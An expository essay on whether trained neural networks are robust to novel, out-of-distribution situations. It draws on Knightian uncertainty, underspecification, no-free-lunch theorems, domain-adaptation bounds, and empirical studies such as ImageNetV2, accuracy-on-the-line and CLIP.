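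The secrecy makes such a test much more convincing than one in which the same people design the agent and the surprises. But somebody still had to think of each novelty, and Holder and colleagues accept that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, similarly distinguishes partially from fully open worlds, and argues that research in partially open ones risks drifting towards problem-specific skills. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They want a fully developed system to go well beyond robustness to novelty and be "antifragile", meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events by experiencing them, as the immune system does.

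### Risk, uncertainty and Friedman's objection

Economists have argued for a century about whether unlisted events differ from ordinary risks. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished probabilities by where they come from. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a fair die without throwing it. To find the chance of a house fire, an insurer has to count how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases. The manufacturer can only estimate the probability of success, and can only estimate how reliable that estimate is.

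Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for the manufacturer's situation and called the measurable kinds "risk". A business can treat a risk as a cost. Champagne makers, for example, lose a fairly constant share of their bottles to bursting and include the loss in the price. The road-sign team's 98% also comes from counting mistakes in a large group of similar cases, so a car maker could set money aside for the other 2%. But the car maker has no comparable figure for the next unlisted thing on the road.

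Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. In a 1976 passage quoted by Lehman and colleagues, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". A standard way to find these probabilities is to offer someone a choice between £100 if it rains tomorrow and £100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, and to vary the number of red balls. If the person is indifferent when there are 30, their probability of rain is 0.3. The same procedure works for the factory or for a war, and it requires no record of similar cases.

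The theory behind this view owes most to the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if they had such probabilities and maximised an expected value. Savage was more cautious than Friedman about where the theory applies. One of his examples is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away, and the consequences of each choice are easy to list, whether the egg is good or bad. This is a small world, where people can follow the proverb "look before you leap". In a large world, following it would mean foreseeing every possible state of affairs and choosing a plan for a whole lifetime. Savage thought this demand ridiculous and held that people must often leave a decision until it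 arises.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King give the best-known reply to Friedman, which Lehman and colleagues also quote: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Nobody could have offered a bet on the invention beforehand, because stating the terms would have required the idea. Much therefore depends on Friedman's word "conceivable". The urn procedure can give a probability for any event, but only once someone can describe it.

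Friedman's side can answer that people may bet on a vaguer event, such as "somebody will invent a better way to move heavy stones". A car could likewise assign a probability to "something not on my list". Suppose this probability is 5% on some stretch of road, and that the loss is 1 for the delay from braking and 100 for driving into something dangerous. If one in ten unlisted things is dangerous, driving on has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, so the car should not brake. If half of them are dangerous, the expected loss is 2.5, so it should. The decision therefore depends on the share of unlisted things that are dangerous. The team could estimate this share from past surprises, which is better than nothing, but this assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones.

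A similar difficulty affects any system that learns by shifting probability among a fixed set of hypotheses. *Embedded World-Models*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI agents, explains that the real world may not be among those hypotheses. When it isn't, evidence moves probability towards the least bad of several wrong hypotheses, just as the team's network has to label the forty-first sign as one of the 40.

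Friedman seems right that a probability can always be assigned. Knight had conceded this in 1921, stressing that business people form probability judgements about unique decisions and act on them. He also accepted that nothing is completely unique, so the difference between statistics and estimates is one of degree. But Friedman's argument gives no reason to think the probabilities are reliable. A neural network fits his "as if" description, since it returns probabilities for every input, including a photograph of a flood. Lehman and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect those probabilities to be sensible far from the training data. The useful part of Knight's distinction is therefore the difference between probabilities with a track record on similar cases and probabilities without one.

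Some policies are better than others even when good probabilities are unavailable. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that carries more fuel than its journey should need. The extra fuel is slightly wasteful in normal conditions, but it helps in many emergencies without anyone having to identify them beforehand.

### Borderline cases

Chadwick and colleagues consider an agent whose model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is novel by the SAIL-ON definition because it breaks an explicit assumption, but they regard it as probably a "nuisance novelty", a technical violation with no real effect. Later in the paper, they suggest drawing missile ranges for their easiest tests from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km. The same 51 km flight would be ordinary to an agent with that distribution as its model,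 since about 31% of missiles would fly at least that far.

How much a change in the world matters depends on the plan as well as the model. An extra kilometre of missile range makes no difference to an aircraft that passes the launcher at 60 km, but an aircraft that passes at 50.5 km may be shot down. In the paper's scenario, the missile's range increases, and an agent that does not recognise the change keeps sending aircraft along the same route, where they are destroyed.

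Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent knows about either. They argue that if novelty depended on an agent's knowledge, agents with different experience could never take the same test. Their definition suits fair comparisons, but it also counts changes that don't affect an agent's observations. The SAIL-ON definition is more useful for judging whether a particular network will handle a new situation, because it concerns the assumptions that network relies on.

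New combinations of familiar parts are harder to classify. If a road scene had 20 features that could each be present or absent, such as rain, a cyclist or a damaged sign, there would be 1,048,576 possible scenes, and the team's 10,000 photographs could cover less than 1% of them. Almost every scene would be a new combination, so a network that handled only the old ones would fail its ordinary test. Knight thought that people can similarly deal with an endlessly varied world because its variety comes from different arrangements of a limited number of properties, which stay fairly constant from one arrangement to the next.

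Knight also doubted that they always do, and when they do not, a new combination can become a novelty in the SAIL-ON sense. A stop sign with snow on it still means stop, but traffic lights lying in the back of a trailer do not control the traffic, even though they look like any others. Lehman and colleagues mention that such lights have confused self-driving cars. They also imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and then finds an unknown variety whose measurements are close to those of edible kinds. A network that interpolates would recommend eating it. Leaving it alone is wiser, because the meal is worth little and the mistake could be fatal. Each measurement is familiar, but the measurements may not be enough to tell whether a new species is safe to eat.

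Finally, a world that never changes can still appear to change. The "big world" hypothesis of Javed and Sutton (2024) is that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In an earlier talk, summarised by the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023), Javed claimed that for many problems the agent cannot even represent the best policy. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent that cannot store all the information in the world. It has to use its limited capacity for whatever matters at present, and as it moves on, it perceives the world as ever-changing (*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

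A fixed world can seem to change when an agent is too small to model all of it at once. Suppose the world is the curve y = x² for x between 0 and 10, and the agent can store only one straight line. The best single line for the whole range is y = 10x − 12.5, which is wrong by up to 12.5. If the agent instead moves along the curve and refits its line for every stretch of length 1, it is never wrong by more than 0.25. The slope of its line rises from about 1 at the start to about 19 at the end, so the world appears to change even though the curve is fixed. A small road-sign network driving through many regions with different conventions would be in a similar position, and its engineers might report that the world had changed.

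This kind of apparent change needs no Knightian uncertainty, because an outside observer with enough memory could write down the whole distribution and give every event a well-founded probability. A possible remedy is to build a larger agent, since a big enough one could store the curve. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue that this remedy has a limit. They treat the agent as a program running inside the environment, so the environment always has more capacity, however large the agent grows. They reward the agent for behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from its own past experience, and show that under this objective any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. Most practical tasks have a different objective, and a road-sign classifier may well be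 large enough for its job. In the paper's experiments, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while networks without the non-linear steps between layers adapted better as they grew.

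## The argument that training does not aim at robustness to novelty

A network might cope with a flooded road or a forty-first type of sign even if its training data contained nothing of the kind. The argument against counting on this has four premises:

1. Training scores a model only on cases from the training distribution.
2. Many models tie on those cases and behave differently on others.
3. Inductive bias breaks the tie, and the training objective does nothing to fit that bias to cases nobody foresaw.
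4. An open world sooner or later presents cases on which the tied models differ.

If these claims are all true, any robustness to novelty in a trained network is a by-product of training for something else. Lehman and colleagues, who make most of this argument, think it may be too optimistic to expect this from methods whose formal descriptions leave out unforeseen events.

Robustness to novelty can arise as a by-product of training, even if training does not select for it. The argument concerns what training selects for, and people often confuse it with the stronger claim that trained networks cannot be robust to novelty. The stronger claim needs a further premise, for instance that none of the tied models is robust, or that training never finds one that is. An example from Lehman and colleagues shows why the difference matters. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the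 North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. Once there, they outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. Natural selection had never tested these mussels in the Great Lakes, so their success there was a by-product of surviving elsewhere.

Lehman and colleagues would reply that evolution has exposed every living lineage to repeated surprises, and those that remain have ways of life that tend to survive them. A network trained on one fixed dataset has not been selected in this way. This is a reason to expect less robustness from networks than from mussels, but it does not prove that networks will fail.

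### What the training score leaves out

Take two classifiers, f and g, that give the same output for every photograph the training distribution can produce, but different outputs for photographs of floods. Every term in the training loss is then the same for both:

if f(x) = g(x) wherever P_train(x) > 0, then loss(f) = loss(g)

This is true of any loss function that averages over the training examples, and of the held-out test. Training still affects how a network responds to floods, because the same weights process every photograph. A training step that improves the recognition of stop signs in the rain will also change the output for a flooded road, but nothing in the procedure checks whether that change is for the better.

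The obvious remedy is to make the training distribution so broad that little remains outside it. Lehman and colleagues concede that very broad data and large networks capture a wide range of useful behaviour, and that much of what people do with language seems to be a form of interpolation in a highly abstract space. The internet also contains Knight's writings and many records of people reasoning their way through the unexpected, so a language model might learn something about handling surprises in general. They consider this possible in theory and leave open how much a model can learn this way.

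Experiments show that broad training data often helps a lot. It leaves fewer situations that are new to the network, but training still does not aim at robustness to the ones that remain. If the team adds a thousand examples of flooded roads to its collection, floods become familiar, but the loss still has no term for situations missing from the collection.

Varying the tasks has a similar limit. Lehman and colleagues describe the best possible behaviour of an agent that trains on a fixed distribution of tasks and must work out which task it faces each time. By the end of training, it has met close variants of every task in the distribution, so it identifies the task as fast as it can and then carries out a solution it already knows. It can get the highest possible score without being able to learn a new kind of task. It may still have that ability, and some models do work out unfamiliar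 rules during use.

### Ties between models

A very small classifier shows how a tie arises. Suppose its only job is to separate stop signs from all other signs, and in the training country every stop sign is a red octagon and every other sign is a blue disc. Let s be +1 for an octagon and −1 for a disc, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The classifier has two weights, a and b, and computes:

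score = a·s + b·c

probability of "stop" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In the training country, s and c are always equal, so a stop sign scores a + b and any other sign scores −(a + b). The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes a and b by the same amount, and their difference keeps its starting value.

Now the car meets a blue octagon, whose score is a − b. If the random starting weights were 0.3 and −0.1, the difference is 0.4 and the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 60%. If they were −0.2 and 0.3, the difference is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. After training, both classifiers label every picture from the training country correctly, and more training on such pictures would not bring their probabilities for the blue octagon any closer together.

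With two yes-or-no features there are four possible signs. Two of them never appear in training, and each of those could be labelled either way, so four rules fit the data perfectly. For the road scenes with 20 such features, a collection of 10,000 different scenes leaves out 1,038,576, and the number of rules that fit is 2 to the power of 1,038,576. Nearly all of these are too absurd for any sensible method to produce, but the argument holds as long as a few reasonable ones differ on the unseen scenes.

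In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others each day, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference.

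A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and a model with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. In the first model, each person infects three others before recovering, and the standard equations put the peak at 30% of the population infected at once. In the second, each person infects 1.4 others and the peak is 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

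They also tested for ties in large networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of a bigger classifier, which shared the same pre-training on a much larger collection and differed only in the last stage of training. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

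| Test images | 50 standard classifiers | 30 with broad pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Heavily altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the standard classifiers' scores varied about twenty times as much as on the ordinary test, and the ordinary scores barely helped predict which copies would do well. Two standard classifiers disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and 51% of images of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. For the pre-trained classifiers, the figures were 9% and 25%.

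But the seed accounts for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation cut the standard classifiers' accuracy by 56 points on average, while copies typically differed by two or three points. Most of the loss must come from something all 50 shared, such as their design and training data, or from detail that pixelation destroys. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed samples only a small part of the set of tied models. Broad pre-training raised accuracy a great deal but did not remove the ties, although these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier.

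The same thing happened with the language model BERT. The researchers trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated a profession with women and the share of that profession's workers who are women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

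Training sometimes selects against the more robust model, because the fragile one scores better. Doctors often draw on the skin around a growth they suspect is cancerous, and in one case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that the photograph lacks. A classifier that ignored the ink would therefore do worse on the training distribution, but better in a clinic that runs the classifier before a doctor has marked the skin.

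### Agents that must have a causal model

A more varied test can distinguish between models that score equally well on a narrower one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved, for one setting, that any agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to calculate the effects of changing one of them. The shifts in the theorem are such changes, and the agent is told which change has occurred. An agent does well if it has low regret, meaning that its expected payoff is close to the best possible.

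The proof recovers the agent's model from the points at which its decision changes. Suppose a self-driving car must decide whether to slow down, which is worth +1 if the road is icy and −1 if it is dry. The best policy is to slow down when the probability of ice is above 50%. An experimenter tells the car that somebody has iced the road with probability q and otherwise left it alone. If the natural probability of ice is r, the overall probability is q + (1 − q)r. A car that begins to slow down at exactly q = 0.375 must be acting as if r were 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

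Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the whole causal network behind the payoff by combining many such questions, except in rare, finely balanced environments. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction error is roughly proportional to the regret. Two agents that pass this test must therefore have nearly the same causal model, so their behaviour can differ only slightly under the shifts the test covers.

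This is a strong reply to the view that success must always rest on surface patterns, but the theorem is about what an agent must know if it is already robust. Richens and Everitt point out that training with a simple reward need not produce such an agent, and cannot do so if the training data do not determine the causal model. Even unlimited examples of inputs and labels from a single distribution do not, in general, reveal whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. The theorem therefore supports the argument for a network trained on one unchanging source, because robustness would require knowledge that the data alone do not supply.

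The theorem also covers changes to a fixed list of variables. Richens and Everitt note that adding variables to the environment does not fit naturally into this scheme, so an agent could have a perfect causal model of ice, brakes and bends that has no variable for a police officer. The proof is for single decisions that do not affect the environment, though the researchers expect it to extend further.

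Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved related results for agents that do well on average and may see only part of their surroundings. The proofs treat prediction as betting. Suppose an event follows a certain action 75% of the time, and the agent has to bet for or against it. An agent that bets against the event 30% of the time wins 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of its bets, a fifth fewer than if it always bet on the event. To keep the shortfall to 2%, it must bet against the event no more than 3% of the time, which requires keeping track of whatever makes the event likely.

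A bet that never comes up cannot lower the agent's score, so Nayebi concludes that good performance selects only for the internal structure that the tasks test. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which an agent whose goals extend only to the next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.

### What breaks the tie

The small sign classifier also shows how inductive bias affects which feature a classifier relies on when two fit the training data equally well. If the camera software records colour as +3 or −3 instead of +1 or −1, and both weights start at zero, the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight because the loss is three times as sensitive to it. By the time the classifier gives an ordinary stop sign a 99.99% probability of being "stop", the shape weight is about 0.92 and the colour weight about 2.76.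 A blue octagon then scores 0.92 − 3 × 2.76, or about −7.4, which gives "stop" a probability of 0.06%.

Every copy of the network, whatever its random seed, would ignore the octagonal shape and give its answer with almost complete confidence. The cause would be a choice of units that makes no difference to the test score. A hundred copies can share a weakness in this way, so comparing them would not reveal it.

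The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning method can find the right bias from the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds, found none of them tasty, and has to predict whether the other two are. One learner continues the pattern and guesses that neither is tasty, while another guesses that both are.

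| Truth about the two untried bowls | Mistakes if the guess is "not tasty" twice | Mistakes if the guess is "tasty" twice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over all possible worlds, every learner gets half of unseen cases wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every world in which a classifier does well on unseen cases, there is an inverse world in which it does correspondingly badly. This no-free-lunch theorem also applies to methods for choosing between learning methods. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who picks whichever method predicts held-out data best with one who picks whichever predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well on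 cases outside the data.

This does not mean that all methods are equally good. Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, uses the average over all worlds as a mathematical tool and does not recommend believing in it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say that weighting all worlds equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the six bowls then carry no information about the other two. They still accept from the theorem that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions must have an inductive bias. Wolpert similarly says that a method succeeds to the extent that it is aligned with the world in which it operates.

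The held-out test measures how well a network's inductive bias is aligned with unseen cases from the training distribution. Engineers replace biases that score badly, which is how they arrived at the biases of current networks. The test does not measure whether these biases are also aligned with cases that the training distribution never produces.

### Simplicity in a lawful world

The most promising answer is that the same bias may work nearly everywhere. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are far simpler than the average over all possible worlds, and that neural networks prefer simple solutions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets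 can usually be compressed much further, so they belong to a tiny, unusually orderly fraction of all possible data.

Neural networks are surprisingly well suited to data with simple underlying patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged them into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks did well enough for the researchers to prove bounds on their errors, even though the pictures had no meaningful spatial layout. GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and untrained language models with random weights also gave simpler sequences higher probabilities.

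If new cases obey the same laws as the training cases, a preference for simple laws should help with both. A network that has learned how objects fall in Germany does not need new data to predict how they fall in Austria. This makes robustness a more likely by-product of training than the no-free-lunch theorem alone would imply, and it is the main reason to doubt the stronger claim that networks cannot be robust.

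But a preference for simplicity does not always decide between rules that fit the training data equally well. "Red means stop" and "octagons mean stop" are both simple, and the colour rule is arguably simpler, since one pixel is enough to apply it. A car also needs to know some conventions, and no law of nature, however simple, implies the meaning of a sign that a government will introduce next spring. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish their question, whether there are whole problems that a learner cannot learn, from failures on out-of-distribution cases. Lehman and colleagues agree that a preference for simplicity may often help, but doubt that it is right for every new situation.

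In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to draw the stronger conclusion that language models in an open world will inevitably make false statements by generalising wrongly to new cases. Xu distinguishes these errors from false statements that contradict the training data, which more training could correct. Errors of generalisation are inevitable, Xu argues, because no finite experience guarantees anything about the future. Bertrand Russell's turkey, for example, was fed at the same time every day until the day of its slaughter, which its past experience gave it no reason to expect. According to Xu, adding a second model to catch the errors would not help, since it would have to generalise too.

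Without a guarantee, any system will probably be wrong sometimes, given unlimited time and tasks. But Xu says the same of people, so this cannot distinguish fragile systems from robust ones. Robustness to novelty also includes failing without great harm, so a robust system can still make mistakes. Xu gives good reasons to expect errors, but they do not show that a trained network must handle new situations badly.

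### How far a score carries over

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, offers something between an average over all worlds and a promise about one. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers, and it limits the error in a new place, called the target, by means of three quantities:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

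The source error is the error on the training distribution. The middle term, ½d, is the largest difference between source and target in how often two classifiers of the kind in use disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this kind achieves. If λ is large, no classifier of this kind does well on both distributions, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

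Suppose a rule based on shape is wrong about 1% of signs both at home and abroad. At home, shape and colour always agree, so a rule based on colour is also wrong about 1%. Abroad, the two rules disagree on 30% of signs. If no other pair's disagreement rate changes by more than this between home and abroad, the bound on either rule's error abroad is 1% + 30% + 2% = 33%, where the 2% is the shape rule's error at home plus its error abroad. The actual error abroad is 1% for the shape rule and about 30% for the colour rule. The bound is correct for both, but it doesn't distinguish between them because they give the same answers at home.

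Engineers can estimate ½d without any labels by mixing photographs from the two places and training a classifier to tell which place each came from. The term is near zero if the classifier does no better than chance, and it reaches 100%, making the bound useless, if the classifier is always right. Large networks can fit even random labels, so they could separate almost any two finite sets of photographs. The bound is therefore mainly informative for much simpler classifiers.

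The estimate requires photographs from the target whatever classifier is used, and λ also depends on their correct labels. A car maker can collect both in Austria before selling any cars there, but not for a sign that does not exist yet, so neither quantity can be measured for that sign until it appears. The bound explains why some transfers work, but it gives no advance assurance about performance on new cases, and a high value does not predict failure.

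### What to do with an unfamiliar case

A network also has to act on its outputs, and here an unreliable probability can be expensive. Take Lehman and colleagues' unknown mushroom, whose cap resembles those of edible kinds, and suppose eating it is worth +1 if it is edible and −1,000 if it is deadly, while leaving it alone is worth nothing. If the network gives "edible" a probability of 99%, the expected value of eating is:

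0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

The agent should leave the mushroom alone, even though it is much more likely to be edible than not. Eating it is worthwhile only if the probability that it is edible is above about 99.9%. An agent that takes the payoffs into account can handle this ordinary risk if 99 in every 100 mushrooms with this output really are edible. For familiar varieties, someone can check this by counting how many are edible.

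There are no past cases of the unknown variety to count. The network might equally have returned 99.99%, just as the sign classifier became almost certain about the blue octagon. The calculation would then give +0.9, and the agent would eat. If half of the unknown varieties with such caps are deadly, the expected value of eating is −499.5. More careful arithmetic does not help, because the error is in the probability used in the calculation.

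Lehman and colleagues doubt that it is enough for the network to recognise that the mushroom is unfamiliar and leave it alone. Methods that estimate uncertainty may miss small differences in the input that matter enormously, and even an agent that knows the situation is new still has to decide what to do. If the forager will otherwise starve, so that leaving the mushroom also means losing 1,000, eating it is the better choice if there is any chance that it is edible. Similarly, a car that stops for everything unfamiliar is dangerous on a motorway, even if it is safe in a car park.

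Hardly anyone disputes that an open world will present novel situations. The better objection is that they are too rare to matter, since most use is routine. Lehman and colleagues grant that many everyday applications may need no special ability to handle the unforeseen, and this is part of their explanation of why current models are useful.

The strength of this objection depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose one case in 1,000 is novel, the network fails on half of these, and each routine success does 1 unit of good. If a failure does 10 units of harm, the average harm from novelty is 0.005 per case, which a company sorting holiday photographs can ignore. If it does 1,000, as with the mushroom, the average is 0.5, or half the benefit of the routine cases. At 10,000 the average is 5, and the system does more harm than good despite being right about 99.95% of the time. The test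 score doesn't measure how often novel cases occur or how much harm failures on them do, so a company that relies on routine use has to find out both in some other way.

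## Whether success on familiar data carries over to unfamiliar data

Networks that score equally well on the training distribution can behave differently on other data, so in principle a test score could be useless for predicting performance on unfamiliar data. Only experiments can show how well it predicts that performance in practice. Many of these experiments use image classifiers, because researchers can collect a second set of test images from a slightly different source.

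### A second test for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated, as closely as they could, the procedure that had produced ImageNet's original test pictures. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Every classifier they tested did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best classifier and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, an influential early network.

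With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues blame a slight difference in difficulty between the two sets, because the results show little sign of the problem Hardt warns about, that a research community can overfit to a test set it has used for years. Such overfitting should have made the newest classifiers lose the most, since they came out of the longest history of tuning. Instead, the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each extra point on the old pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the old set.

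A shift too subtle for the researchers to avoid thus reduced the classifiers' accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years. Still, the classifiers that were more accurate on the old pictures were nearly always more accurate on the new ones.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how general this is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to the large networks of the time, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They put both accuracies on a stretched scale, the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many shifts the models then fell almost exactly on a straight line:

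probit(accuracy on new data) = a · probit(accuracy on old data) + b

The ImageNet scores above show why the stretching helps. On the probit scale, the best classifier's drop from 82.9% to 72.2% is 0.36, and AlexNet's drop is 0.31. The drop for a much weaker method, from 35.1% to 24.1%, is 0.32.

Across 219 ImageNet models, a straight line relating scores on familiar data to scores on unfamiliar data accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the unfamiliar-data scores. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the figure was 98.4%, although the training images came from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Training a model for longer, changing its design or using a smaller training set changed both scores, but they still followed the same line.

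These results show far less scatter than Ben-David and colleagues' theorem allows. On these shifts, people who worked only to improve in-distribution scores reliably improved out-of-distribution scores too. This is the best evidence that robustness can be a by-product of ordinary training, at least when the new data differ only mildly from the old.

D'Amour and colleagues found, by contrast, that scores on ordinary images barely predicted which of 50 copies of a classifier would do well on pixelated images. The two results are compatible because all 50 copies scored about 75.9% on ordinary images, and the differences between them were too small to predict much. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested had scores ranging from 21% to 83%.

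Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the line requires data from the new source. Its slope and height differ between shifts, so an engineer has to collect labelled examples before drawing it. The set of possible labels also stayed the same in these experiments.

### Where better scores on old data mean worse scores on new data

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The most striking involved Camelyon17, a collection of images of lymph-node tissue in which a classifier has to detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently, and the test images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model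 over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Training on artificially altered images reduced it, but much of it remained.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues examined the same images more closely. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each one many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes made accuracy slightly better at the familiar hospitals and worse at the new one. The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which produced a much wider range of scores. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased across these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital rose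 to a peak and then fell.

Such a reversal requires a feature that helps on the old data and misleads on the new, such as the ink on photographs of suspected skin cancers. Suppose a tissue classifier that relies partly on staining is right 97% of the time at the familiar hospitals and 70% at the new one, while a classifier that ignores staining is right 94% of the time at both. A team that compares the two on held-out images from the familiar hospitals will choose the first, and testing on more of those images would only make the team more confident in that choice.

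Earlier researchers had missed the pattern. A large comparison by Wenzel and colleagues found no case in which a better score on old data went with a worse one on new data. Teney and colleagues reproduced that finding from their own results by keeping only the networks trained for ten passes and plotting all the seeds together, which turned the downward slopes into a vertical band of points. They also found reversals, to different extents, in four of five further datasets. Robustness researchers use these datasets, often because their shifts are troublesome, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often reversals happen in ordinary applications. The reversals do show that the usual practice of stopping training when the held-out score peaks can discard the most robust model.

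### Why CLIP loses less accuracy

For several years, no new training technique made ImageNet models more accurate on unfamiliar images than their accuracy on familiar ones predicted. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web, then exceeded that prediction by a wide margin. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that its accuracy fell by 6 points on the re-collected ImageNet pictures, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

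To compare models of different accuracy, they use a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy that the ImageNet line predicts

On the line fitted by Recht and colleagues, a model that scores 75% on the old pictures would score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, on the new ones. If it scores 69% instead, it has an effective robustness of 6 points. Another model may score higher on both sets but have no effective robustness because it falls on the line.

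CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested which of them made it more robust. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The text added no robustness. In a second experiment, they used 15 million web photographs and reduced each caption to a class label by simple word matching. Training on these labels, without any language model, roughly matched CLIP-style training on the same pictures. The number of pictures did not explain CLIP's advantage either, since earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the advantage comes almost entirely from the greater diversity of CLIP's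 training pictures.

The diversity of CLIP's training data could explain its robustness in two ways. Seeing many kinds of picture might teach a network to recognise objects in ways that also work for kinds it has never seen. Or the web collection might contain pictures much like those in the tests. Only the first would be evidence that CLIP can handle unfamiliar data. One of the standard tests, for example, consists of black-and-white sketches. Sketches are rare in ImageNet, but a collection of 400 million web pictures will include many, so for CLIP this may hardly be a test on unfamiliar data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

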